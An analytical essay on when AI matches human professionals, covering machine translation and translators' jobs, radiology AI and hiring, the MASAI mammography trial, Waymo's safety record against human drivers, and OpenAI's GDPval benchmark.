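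Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, date the change more precisely, using the WMT contests in which annotators classify each error by type and severity. The human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of three in 2024. Coming second or sixth in a field of 15 or more can be partly bad luck, so the 2025 clusters are better evidence. Together, the ranks and clusters suggest that the best machines overtook WMT's human translators in many language pairs around 2024, six years after Microsoft's announcement.

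WMT's human translators, however, are not the best translators alive. Kim and colleagues report that between 19% and 87% of the passages in the human versions contained at least one error, depending on the language pair. The worst case was Chinese to English in 2023, where the human version ranked 12th of 16. Years earlier, Hassan and colleagues had complained that some people who supply such translations barely know one of the languages, or start from a machine's draft without saying so. A system that matches these translators matches what a buyer may get for an ordinary fee, a standard that is probably more relevant to employment than to literature.

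The Tencent team found an accuracy problem in 56% of its previous model's translations of 5,000 real-world texts. That rate seems less disqualifying given how often professional translators make mistakes, although the figures for machines and humans come from different texts and different ways of counting.

People may still be able to improve machine translations by correcting them. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports how an automatic judge based on a language model ranked the entries in the 2026 contest. Machine translations corrected by people had the best average rank, 1.3, while human translations from scratch averaged 13.3. In Microsoft's 2018 test, translations from scratch had scored higher than corrected ones. If the new ranking is right, translation has reached the stage that chess reached in 2005, when a person with a program could beat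 either alone. But an automatic judge may favour translations that follow the structure of the original, as corrected machine output does. WMT's official ranking is the better test because it uses human judges (WMT, 2026).

### Translators lost work before machines matched them

A machine can take over some of a professional's work without being as good as the professional. A clumsy but free translation is good enough for a tourist reading a menu, and it may be good enough for a shop with 10,000 product descriptions.

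Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, estimated how much work translators lost in this way by comparing 695 local labour markets in the United States from 2010 to 2023. They used searches for Google Translate to measure how widely people in each area used machine translation. Translators' employment grew more slowly where use grew faster, by about 0.7 percentage points for each extra percentage point of use. They estimate that this amounted to more than 28,000 fewer jobs over the whole period than there would otherwise have been.

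Searches are an indirect measure, and areas with more searches for Google Translate also differ in other ways. An area with many new immigrants probably has more searches and more work for translators, which would make the estimated harm too small. An area where firms are cutting costs might have more searches and fewer translators for reasons unrelated to the quality of the software, which would make the estimate too large. Statistical controls can remove only some of this bias. The direction of the result is believable, but the figure of 28,000 is rough.

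Most of the lost jobs are ones that were never created. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the United States had about 58,000 interpreters and translators in 2010, 76,000 in 2018 and 78,000 in 2023. Average growth fell from over 3% a year before Microsoft's claim to about 0.6% a year after it.

Other factors explain this apparent break better than human parity does. The later period includes the pandemic, which closed courts and emptied conference halls, and the count includes interpreters, whose work is spoken. Microsoft's winning system was not on sale in 2018, so it is unlikely to have displaced anyone that year. Free services had improved a great deal in late 2016, when Google moved its translator to neural networks, and they kept improving. An employer in 2018 would have noticed another year of better software but not the arrival of human parity.

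There is evidence of a sharper change after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. In *AI and Jobs*, Dandan Qiao, Huaxia Rui and Qian Xiong (2023) studied a large online freelancing platform before and after the release. Translators' work and earnings fell, while those of web developers rose. In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members, and 36% of the translators who replied said they had already lost work to generative AI. Members who had lost work were probably more likely to reply, but the result is consistent with the platform data.

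This fall also came too early for human parity to explain it. In the 2022 and 2023 contests that Kim and colleagues examined, the human translation was still the best in most language pairs. With ChatGPT, however, a customer could now ask for a particular tone, paste in a glossary, or have a paragraph redone, all at almost no cost. Translators' losses therefore began at least a decade before machines overtook WMT's human translators, and sped up a year or two before machines did so.

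### What CheXNet measured

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

The first prominent claim that it had done so came a year later. In *CheXNet*, Pranav Rajpurkar, Jeremy Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network on a public collection of more than 100,000 chest X-rays. They then tested the network and four Stanford radiologists on detecting pneumonia in the same 420 images.

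The F1 score combines the share of the images a reader flags that show pneumonia with the share of the images showing pneumonia that the reader flags. A perfect reader scores 1. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the four radiologists averaged 0.387, a statistically significant difference. One radiologist scored 0.442, slightly better than the program.

These scores are low for everyone because there was no independent record of who had pneumonia. The researchers used the radiologists' own readings as the standard, so the test measured agreement among readers, and radiologists often disagree about pneumonia on an X-ray. The radiologists also worked without the patient's history or earlier images, which they would normally consult. Similarly, Microsoft's raters judged sentences without seeing the rest of the article. In both tests, the researchers removed context that people use and the machine could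 not, and found little or no human advantage.

### What happened to radiologists

Radiologists did not become scarce in the way Hinton expected. Steve Lohr reported in the *New York Times* in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, one of the largest American hospital groups, employed over 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. It also used more than 250 AI models, many of them in radiology. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly and had been thinking only of image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

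Deena Mousa (2025) reports in *The algorithm will see you now* that training programmes across the United States offered a record 1,208 posts in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. The average radiologist earned $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by roughly 36% over the same decade, so the real gain was about 9%. The Royal College of Radiologists estimated in its 2024 census that Britain had 29% fewer radiologists than it needed. The college represents the profession and has an interest in finding a shortage, but high pay and unfilled posts in the United States suggest a real one.

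Radiologists might have done even better without AI, so this doesn't prove that it had no effect. It does show that anyone who followed Hinton's advice made a mistake. Some people may have followed it. Bo Gong and colleagues (2019) surveyed Canadian medical students and found that a sixth of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice had ruled it out because of AI. An American student who started specialist training in 2017 would have finished in the early 2020s and had a wide choice of jobs.

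### Why hospitals kept hiring

CheXNet and most of its successors perform only a few specific tasks. A radiologist who examines a chest scan for pneumonia will also notice a broken rib, a swollen lymph node or a misplaced tube. Mousa counts over 700 radiology products with US regulatory approval, but they cluster around a few conditions, such as stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer. A hospital that bought dozens of them would still need someone to look for everything else.

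General-purpose models could remove this obstacle, and they have improved quickly. In *Radiology's Last Exam*, Suvrankar Datta and colleagues (2025) compared radiologists with AI models on 50 difficult cases. Qualified radiologists got 83% right, trainees got 45%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 got 30%. About two months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 51% on the same cases, more than the trainees. Narrowness will therefore explain less after 2025 than it did before.

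Programs also did worse at hospitals that had not supplied their training data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from two American institutions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.93 on new images from those institutions and 0.82 on images from a third hospital.

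The reason was that the network had partly learned to recognise the hospital. About 34% of the X-rays from one institution showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other, so the source of an image was a strong predictor of the diagnosis. The network could identify the source from small differences, such as the metal markers that technicians place in the picture. This clue is useless at a third hospital. Radiologists also have to adjust when they change hospitals, but they don't diagnose pneumonia from the style of the markers. A hospital therefore has to test a program on its own patients to find out how well it will work for them.

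The third obstacle is that someone has to answer for mistakes. A hospital that lets software issue reports by itself takes on a risk that malpractice insurers may refuse to cover, so in most cases a radiologist still signs every report. Even when AI only advises, a radiologist who wrongly overrules it is in a worse legal position than one who never had it. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, and about 73% did so when an AI had spotted the bleed.

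A manufacturer can overcome the liability barrier by accepting responsibility for its program's errors. The maker of IDx-DR did this when the US regulator authorised the program in 2018 to screen for diabetic retinopathy without a doctor reading the images. Two years earlier, Google's system had performed about as well as doctors on the same disease. IDx-DR has a narrow task and uses a standard camera, and a positive result only sends the patient to a specialist.

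Finally, the number of scans has grown. David Brenner and Eric Hall estimate that US hospitals and clinics carried out about 3 million CT scans in 1980, and Rebecca Smith-Bindman and colleagues estimate that they carried out 93 million in 2023. Many people expect AI to add to this growth, because cheaper readings would lower the price of scans and so increase demand.

Lower prices alone are unlikely to increase demand for scans much. Suppose a scan costs $300, including $75 for the radiologist. Even free readings would lower the price by only a quarter, and insured patients would barely notice. Speed probably matters more. Once hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists could read more scans in a day and doctors got results sooner, so scans became worth ordering in cases where results used to arrive too late. An ageing population and cautious emergency departments add to demand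 whether or not AI improves. While patients are waiting for results, any time saved by software shortens the queue before it eliminates jobs.

### What radiologists do with an AI's opinion

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar (who had also led the CheXNet study) and Tobias Salz tested whether a radiologist with AI does better than either alone. They had 180 professional radiologists read chest X-rays under four conditions, with or without the patient's clinical history and with or without an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease. The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

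Clinical histories improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but the AI's estimates did not on average. The estimates made diagnoses better when the AI was confident and worse when it was unsure. The radiologists also took slightly longer when they had the estimates.

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's opinion too little weight compared with their own and treated it as independent evidence, even though both opinions came from the same image. If a faint shadow causes both to make the same mistake, their agreement adds almost no evidence, but the radiologists took it as confirmation. The researchers concluded that unless training can correct these errors, a hospital should usually send a case to either the AI or a radiologist, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI.

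This result counts against the idea that human parity frees up labour. The software was already better than most of the people using it, yet it saved no time and did not make them more accurate. A hospital would have had to reorganise the work to gain from it.

A Swedish trial called MASAI reorganised how radiologists read screening mammograms. Normally, two radiologists there read every one. From 2021 to 2022, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard procedure or to one in which a program first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the low- and medium-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the program's marks available to them.

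The AI procedure cut the number of readings by 44% and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure. The final results, which Jessie Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, cover cancers found between screenings, including any that the screening had missed. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that the AI procedure was not appreciably worse, which was the trial's main question. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and both procedures correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

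The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. Some of those might never have caused harm, and only longer follow-up can show how many. The evidence for the saving in labour is stronger, though at least one radiologist still looked at every mammogram. MASAI shows that a program and one radiologist can replace two radiologists in most cases, but it did not test whether the program could replace both.

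### What separates the two occupations

The cost of an error is the most obvious difference. Suppose a machine makes one serious mistake in every 100 items. If each mistake in a product description costs the shop $20 in returned goods, the expected loss is 20 cents per description, too little to justify paying a person to check them all. If each missed tumour costs $500,000 in damages and treatment, the expected loss at the same error rate is $5,000 per scan, so the hospital will pay $75 for a second look.

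The same difference exists within translation. Since 2024, US rules on discrimination in health care have required hospitals to have a qualified human translator review machine translations of critical documents. Errors in contracts, court papers and drug leaflets can also have serious consequences, so translators of these documents will probably keep more of their work than translators of hotel reviews. By the same reasoning, software will probably take over first in the parts of radiology where mistakes are easy to correct.

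The two occupations also differ in who decides to use the machine. Anyone can paste a letter into a free translator, and no law reserves translation as such for professionals. A patient cannot take an X-ray to a cheaper program in the same way, because the hospital, the regulator and the insurer all have to agree first. This is one reason radiology programs took years to find customers, while millions of people were using translation programs long before the translations were good.

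The last difference is how much of the job the task makes up. *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist* (Jaspreet Dhanoa and colleagues, 2013) reports that radiologists observed at work in Canadian hospitals spent about 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on other work, such as procedures, supervising scans, teaching and talking to other doctors. A freelance translator also deals with clients, but mostly sells translated words.

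Suppose AI halves the time that the core task takes. A radiologist's work per scan falls by 18%, so 22% more scans would keep everyone fully employed. For a translator who spends 90% of the day translating, the work falls by 45%, and customers would have to want 82% more words. If AI did the core task by itself, the radiologist would still have 64% of the old work per scan and the translator 10%. Growth economists call such remaining tasks weak links because they limit what the whole process can produce. They are also the tasks workers can still charge for, except those that were needed only because the worker did the core task. For example, some of a radiologist's conversations with other doctors happen only because the radiologist read the scan.

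## Driverless cars and how much safer than a human they must be

When software reads a scan, a radiologist usually still signs the report. A robotaxi has no human driver, so governments and companies have to decide in advance how well it must drive. They can require it to match human drivers or to be several times safer, but either standard depends heavily on which human drivers they compare it with.

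### Britain's careful and competent driver

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a self-driving vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. Ministers must publish principles for judging this, and in June 2026 they were still consulting on a draft. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that the principles aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that British roads are safer with them than without them.

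A careful and competent driver is safer than the average one. British law already uses almost the same phrase to define the offence of careless driving, which is driving below the standard expected of "a competent and careful driver". The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Drunk drivers are involved in about 30% of American road deaths. Suppose they drive 2% of the miles. The other 98% of miles then account for 70% of the deaths, a rate 29% below the average. Leaving out tired and distracted drivers would lower the rate further. PACTS (2024), a British road-safety council that advises Parliament, says the Act sets "a high bar".

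The standard is also hard to measure, because nobody records how many miles people drive carefully. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, compares its software in simulations with a sober, attentive driver, but says it can't calculate a reliable real-world crash rate for such drivers, and British regulators will have the same problem.

Cars that drive as well as careful people could still increase deaths if they mostly replaced bus journeys or added new trips. The Act's second aim covers this risk, which the first does not.

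### How many miles it takes to prove parity

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research institute RAND, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was no more deadly than people. If a fleet causes p deaths per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

The American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of driving without a death falls to 5% after about 3 / 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million. If a fleet drives this far without a death, that shows with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human one. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the distance. A single death raises it to about 435 million miles, and Kalra and Paddock estimate that showing a death rate 20% lower than the human one would take about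 11 billion.

A fleet that exactly matched human drivers would pass the 275-million-mile test only 5% of the time, while one that was five times as safe would pass about 55% of the time. In practice, a company can prove that its cars are as safe as human drivers only if they are much safer.

Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. Here is the same calculation with the human crash rates that Waymo uses for the cities where it operates:

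| Event | Human rate per million miles | Event-free miles needed to show parity |
|---|---|---|
| Death (US average) | 0.0109 | 275 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Crash that sets off an airbag | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |

Waymo launched with much less evidence than any of these. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), its cars had driven 65,000 miles without a human at the wheel by the end of September 2020. The next month it opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix. An average Phoenix driver would expect about 0.13 injury crashes over that distance, so even a record with no injury crashes would have shown almost nothing about how safe the cars were. Waymo relied mainly on about 6 million miles driven with a trained operator in the driving seat, and on simulations of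 what the car would have done if the operator had not taken over.

### The case for launching early

Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves argued in 2017 that regulators should not wait for self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. They modelled American road deaths under a policy that allows the cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver, and under policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* estimates that the earlier launch would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes the report's finding that the 10% policy saved more lives in the long term under every combination of conditions tested.

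The initial 10% improvement in safety accounts for few of these lives. The United States had about 35,000 road deaths a year at the time, so if self-driving cars drove a fifth of all miles, a 10% improvement would save about 700 people a year. An early launch saves more lives by giving the cars time to spread and developers more driving to learn from. Suppose that in year fifteen the cars are 75% safer than people. They would save about 13,000 lives that year if they had launched early and drove half of all miles, compared with about 2,600 if they had launched late and drove a tenth.

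This argument depends on the cars staying on the road and continuing to improve, and early crashes could prevent both. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian in San Francisco into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then Waymo's main American rival. The Cruise car hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because regulators believed the company had held back information about the dragging. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later. Waymo kept its permits, so the damage was mostly confined to one company, but a public that expected near-perfect machines could have turned against all driverless cars.

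### Why people want cars several times safer

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people in Tianjin, China. Each respondent saw traffic risks of various sizes, for either human-driven or self-driving cars, and said whether they would accept them. The researchers used these answers to work out the levels of risk at which the two kinds of car were equally acceptable. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe for people to accept them equally, which means 75% to 80% fewer deaths per mile.

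In *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, Liu told an interviewer that a single survey was not conclusive. Later studies also suggest that people want driverless cars to be safer than human drivers, but they offer less support for the exact multiple. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor* (2026) reviews several, including a 2020 experiment in which matching human safety was far from enough for people to accept the cars. In 2021 Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan reported three studies of more than 4,500 people, who also wanted very high levels of safety.

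Shariff and colleagues attribute this partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. To someone who believes this, a car only slightly safer than the average driver seems less safe than driving themselves. This is reasonable for sober and attentive drivers. But in the drunk-driving example above, the other drivers were only about 1.4 times as safe as the average, so being a good driver does not justify asking for a car that is four or five times as safe.

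The other reasons are specific to machines. People trust an algorithm less than a person with the same record, feel more outrage when a machine causes harm, and prefer a human to be in control even if the outcome is the same. Basing safety policy on these feelings is a mistake if it keeps a safer car off the road. But there are better reasons to want a margin. One software fault can affect a whole fleet on the same day, whereas a driver who falls asleep affects one car. And when a company's evidence is thin, a car it claims is much safer than a human could still be safer even if the claim is somewhat overstated.

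### Waymo's crash record

By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel. It compares its crashes with those of all human drivers in the same areas, adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, and leaves out freeways. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82% fewer that set off an airbag, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The totals for some types of injury crash are:

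| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The totals imply about 182 injury crashes, compared with an expected 1,023. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction, by a standard calculation, is about 79% to 85%. For serious injuries it is wider, about 85% to 99%, because Waymo had only three such crashes. These intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crash count but not for errors in the human baseline.

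Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions, and in most rear-end collisions involving a Waymo, the other driver runs into it. *Rise of the machines* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, found that Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

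The IIHS study matters most because Waymo's own staff produced much of the earlier evidence. It covers about 50 million driverless miles, on which Waymo had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police. That is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, with a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 76% that accounts only for chance variation in Waymo's crash count. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* shows that results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) notes that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

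Waymo is about 5.6 times as safe as the average driver on injuries, which is more than Liu's respondents asked for, but about three times as safe on all police-reportable crashes, which is less than they asked for. The survey was about deaths, though, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths alone. It has driven close to RAND's 275 million miles, but not without deaths. In January 2025, for instance, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others.

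### Objections to the human baseline

Streetsblog USA argues that American drivers are too low a standard for driverless cars. Britain has about 1,600 road deaths a year over some 330 billion vehicle miles, less than half the American rate per mile. Driverless cars that only matched American drivers would therefore make British roads more dangerous.

TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) points out that the baseline includes impaired drivers and that Waymos mostly use low-speed streets. Neither point reverses the result. Careful drivers would need an injury-crash rate below a fifth of the average to match Waymo's. The human figures also come from the kinds of street that Waymo uses, so the comparison doesn't measure its safety on freeways. The newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the gap. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability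 Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than for the latest models.

Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects to the small sample and to the amount of cleaning the data needed. The objection to the sample size is weak. Although human drivers covered 222 billion miles in the IIHS comparison, the precision depends mainly on the number of Waymo crashes, and 64 is enough to detect a difference this large. The objection to data cleaning is more serious. Companies must report even slight contact to the federal regulator, while people often don't report minor crashes, so researchers have to decide which of the companies' reports to count. Waymo also adjusts its human baseline for injuries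 upward to account for unreported crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

Empty cars also make Waymo's crashes look milder. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that about half of driverless crashes involved a car with nobody aboard. People were hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and 66% of comparable crashes by human drivers, and the empty cars accounted for about 42% of that gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell as much as injury crashes did. That is a good answer for the crash rate, but part of the reduction in injuries must come from having fewer people in the cars.

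Empty miles matter for Britain's second aim too. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California between July and September 2026 had no passenger, so the cars drove 1.9 miles for every mile with a passenger. At Waymo's average injury rate, they would have about 1.3 injury crashes per million passenger-carrying miles, compared with 3.8 per million miles for human drivers. The roads still become safer if passengers would otherwise have driven, but not if they would have walked or taken a train.

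### Robotaxis spread before they were cheap

By the end of 2023, driverless cars had plausibly matched human drivers on injury crashes. Earlier that year, Waymo (2023) reported two police-reportable collisions in its first million driverless miles. An average human driver would be expected to have four over that distance, based on the rate in the IIHS study, but would have two or fewer by chance nearly a quarter of the time. In December, Waymo researchers published a comparison with human drivers over 7.1 million miles. According to Jang, it found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes.

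| Date | Waymo's service | Safety evidence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Opens to the public in Phoenix | 65,000 driverless miles |
| May 2023 | 10,000 rides a week | Just over 1 million miles; too few to prove parity |
| December 2023 | Paid rides in Phoenix and San Francisco | 7.1 million miles; parity on injuries plausible |
| April 2025 | 250,000 rides a week | A company study of 56.7 million miles |
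| September 2026 | 14 cities; about 357,000 rides a week in California alone | 271.3 million miles to June; IIHS study |

Waymo's cars were already far safer than the average driver when the first solid figures appeared, so nobody can say how long they stayed near human level. They probably passed it while an operator still sat at the wheel. California approved round-the-clock paid service in San Francisco in August 2023, before those figures appeared. Most of the growth came later, according to the ride counts for 2023 and 2025 in eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities in September 2026, and Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage the following month, according to Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. Growth has slowed, however.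 California rides in September were up 50% on a year earlier, whereas total rides rose 25-fold over the two years to April 2025.

Cost parity seems to have come later than safety parity, if it has come at all. Alphabet does not publish Waymo's cost per ride, so fares are the nearest substitute. The price-comparison company Obi found that the average Waymo fare in San Francisco in spring 2025 was $20.43, compared with $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. Many passengers were willing to pay extra to ride without a driver, but the Alphabet division that includes Waymo was still losing billions of dollars a year.

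Hubbard's figures show why most of the cost of a ride remains without a driver. The average California ride carried a passenger 4.25 miles, but the cars drove about 8.2 miles per ride, including the miles they drove empty. If a car costs $1 a mile to run, each ride costs about $8.20, nearly half of it for driving empty. Remote staff also helped the cars about four times per 100 rides.

The United States has no federal safety score that a robotaxi must reach before it carries passengers. Waymo launched when it judged that its cars posed no "unreasonable risk", and in California it also needed state permits. The timing did not depend on proof that the cars were as safe as human drivers, on meeting the public's demand for cars four or five times as safe, or on cost parity. Waymo uses crash comparisons to check its judgement after launch. The pace of expansion has since depended on permits, public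 trust and investors' willingness to cover losses. Britain's Act makes a human standard a condition of authorisation, but a company with a new system will have few driverless miles to show, so regulators will have to judge it largely on tests and simulations.

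## GDPval, which compares AI with professionals on samples of their work

Nobody records how well accountants, nurses or sales managers do their paperwork the way police and insurers record car crashes, so researchers who want to compare AI with people in such jobs have to collect samples of the work and pay someone to judge them. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) did this for OpenAI in *GDPval*, which covers 44 occupations. They first found that the best AI models were approaching the quality of experts' work. In a 2026 conference poster on *GDPval*, they said that the best models matched or exceeded it.

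### How the test works

Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector they chose the occupations with the highest total pay, usually five, provided that at least 60% of the occupation's tasks were digital. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, classified the tasks as digital or not. People in the 44 chosen occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

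Professionals then wrote tasks based on work they had done. They needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average. OpenAI accepted about one applicant in ten. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the deliverable the professional produced. Reviewers checked each task about five times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI has published 220 of them. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average, though half of the public ones take five hours or less.

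One task is set at a private golf club in Hawaii that lets people stay on the property while they buy or build a house. The AI plays a concierge who has to write the club's official procedure for booking these stays, as a branded PDF that works on screen and on paper. It gets two Word files, one with the steps and one with screenshots to include.

A grader from the same occupation then compares the AI's deliverable with the professional's, both unlabeled, and picks the better one or rates them equal. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on each public task and had three graders judge each result, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model.

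GDPval compares the quality of work on individual tasks, not its price or speed. The human baseline for each task is the work of one experienced professional, whom OpenAI chose partly for a record of promotion. That person is probably better than the median worker in the occupation, so AI could outperform the median worker before it matches the professionals in GDPval.

### The parity line and the scores

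OpenAI's headline figure is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which graders rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The parity line on the poster is at 50%.

A win-or-tie rate of 50% is too low to show parity with professionals. At that rate, a system loses half its comparisons, so if there are any ties, it wins fewer than it loses. Wins equal losses when the win-or-tie rate is 50% plus half the share of ties.

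GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, won 50% of its comparisons at its highest reasoning setting, tied 21% and lost 29%. With the same share of ties, the two definitions of parity look like this:

| | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's parity line | 29% | 21% | 50% | 50% |
| Wins equal losses | 39.5% | 21% | 39.5% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 21% | 29% | 71% |

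GPT-5.2 was past both lines, but the 71% figure overstates its lead because it counts ties as wins. If a tie counts as half a win, as in chess, GPT-5.2 scored 60.5%. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of about 74 points, which the best chess programs used to gain in a year and a half.

These are the main scores OpenAI has published:

| Model | Date of score | Win-or-tie rate | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
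| Claude Opus 4.1 | October 2025 | 47.6% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 74% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | 15.1% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was behind the professionals on either definition. (Patwardhan and colleagues described its 47.6% as "just over half" of the tasks in the first version of the paper and corrected this to "just under half" in the final version.) GPT-5.2 came out about four months after Claude Opus 4.1 and was clearly ahead of the professionals, so AI was near their level for a few months at most.

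AI also approached that level quickly. The paper's appendix gives a win rate of 12.5% for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The rise from 12.5% to 84.9% in two years is a gain of roughly 640 Elo points, which took chess programs about thirteen years to make. This conversion is rough because it counts ties as wins. The last increase in the table may not be real, since with only 220 tasks the margin of error could be almost five percentage points either way.

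OpenAI designed the test and publishes its own products' scores on it, which is a reason for caution. But a competitor's model scored highest in the first results, so the test doesn't seem to have favoured OpenAI at first.

### How much the scores show

Professionals often disagree about which deliverable is better. Patwardhan and colleagues report that two graders of the same work agreed 71% of the time, with half credit when only one called a tie. On this measure, two graders giving random verdicts in the same proportions of wins, ties and losses that GPT-5.2 received would agree 54% of the time. Random disagreement mostly averages out over nearly 2,000 comparisons, but it also pulls scores towards an even result, so if AI is ahead, the scores may understate its lead.

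Averaging the judgments of many graders does not remove preferences that the graders share. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its files for formatting faults before submitting them raised its win rate by five percentage points. Layout belongs in the comparison because clients care about it too, but a model can gain those five points without getting better at law or accounting.

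Graders may also have guessed which deliverable came from AI. OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They removed model names from the file names but left the style and content alone, because changing them would have changed the work they were testing. A grader who recognises AI work might mark it down out of dislike or up out of admiration, so the direction of any bias is unknown.

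A more serious limitation is that the tasks come with their instructions and materials already prepared. At the golf club, somebody had already worked out the booking procedure and taken the screenshots. For a real concierge, finding out how bookings work and getting colleagues to agree on the steps could take longer than writing the PDF. Patwardhan and colleagues tested this by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data in the files. GPT-5 did worse, largely because it struggled to work out the missing context. The AI also gets only one attempt and no feedback from a client. The researchers say they are working on more interactive versions. AI has scored much lower on the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of whole freelance projects.

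GDPval also leaves out physical work, conversations with other people, and anything that needs confidential data or a company's own software. The public tasks cover 26 of the 41 broad kinds of activity in the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, but only 208 of 1,470 specific tasks. A model could match registered nurses on the documents they produce and still be far from matching them at their whole job. Their inclusion among the 44 "predominantly digital" occupations suggests that GPT-4o was generous in classifying tasks as digital.

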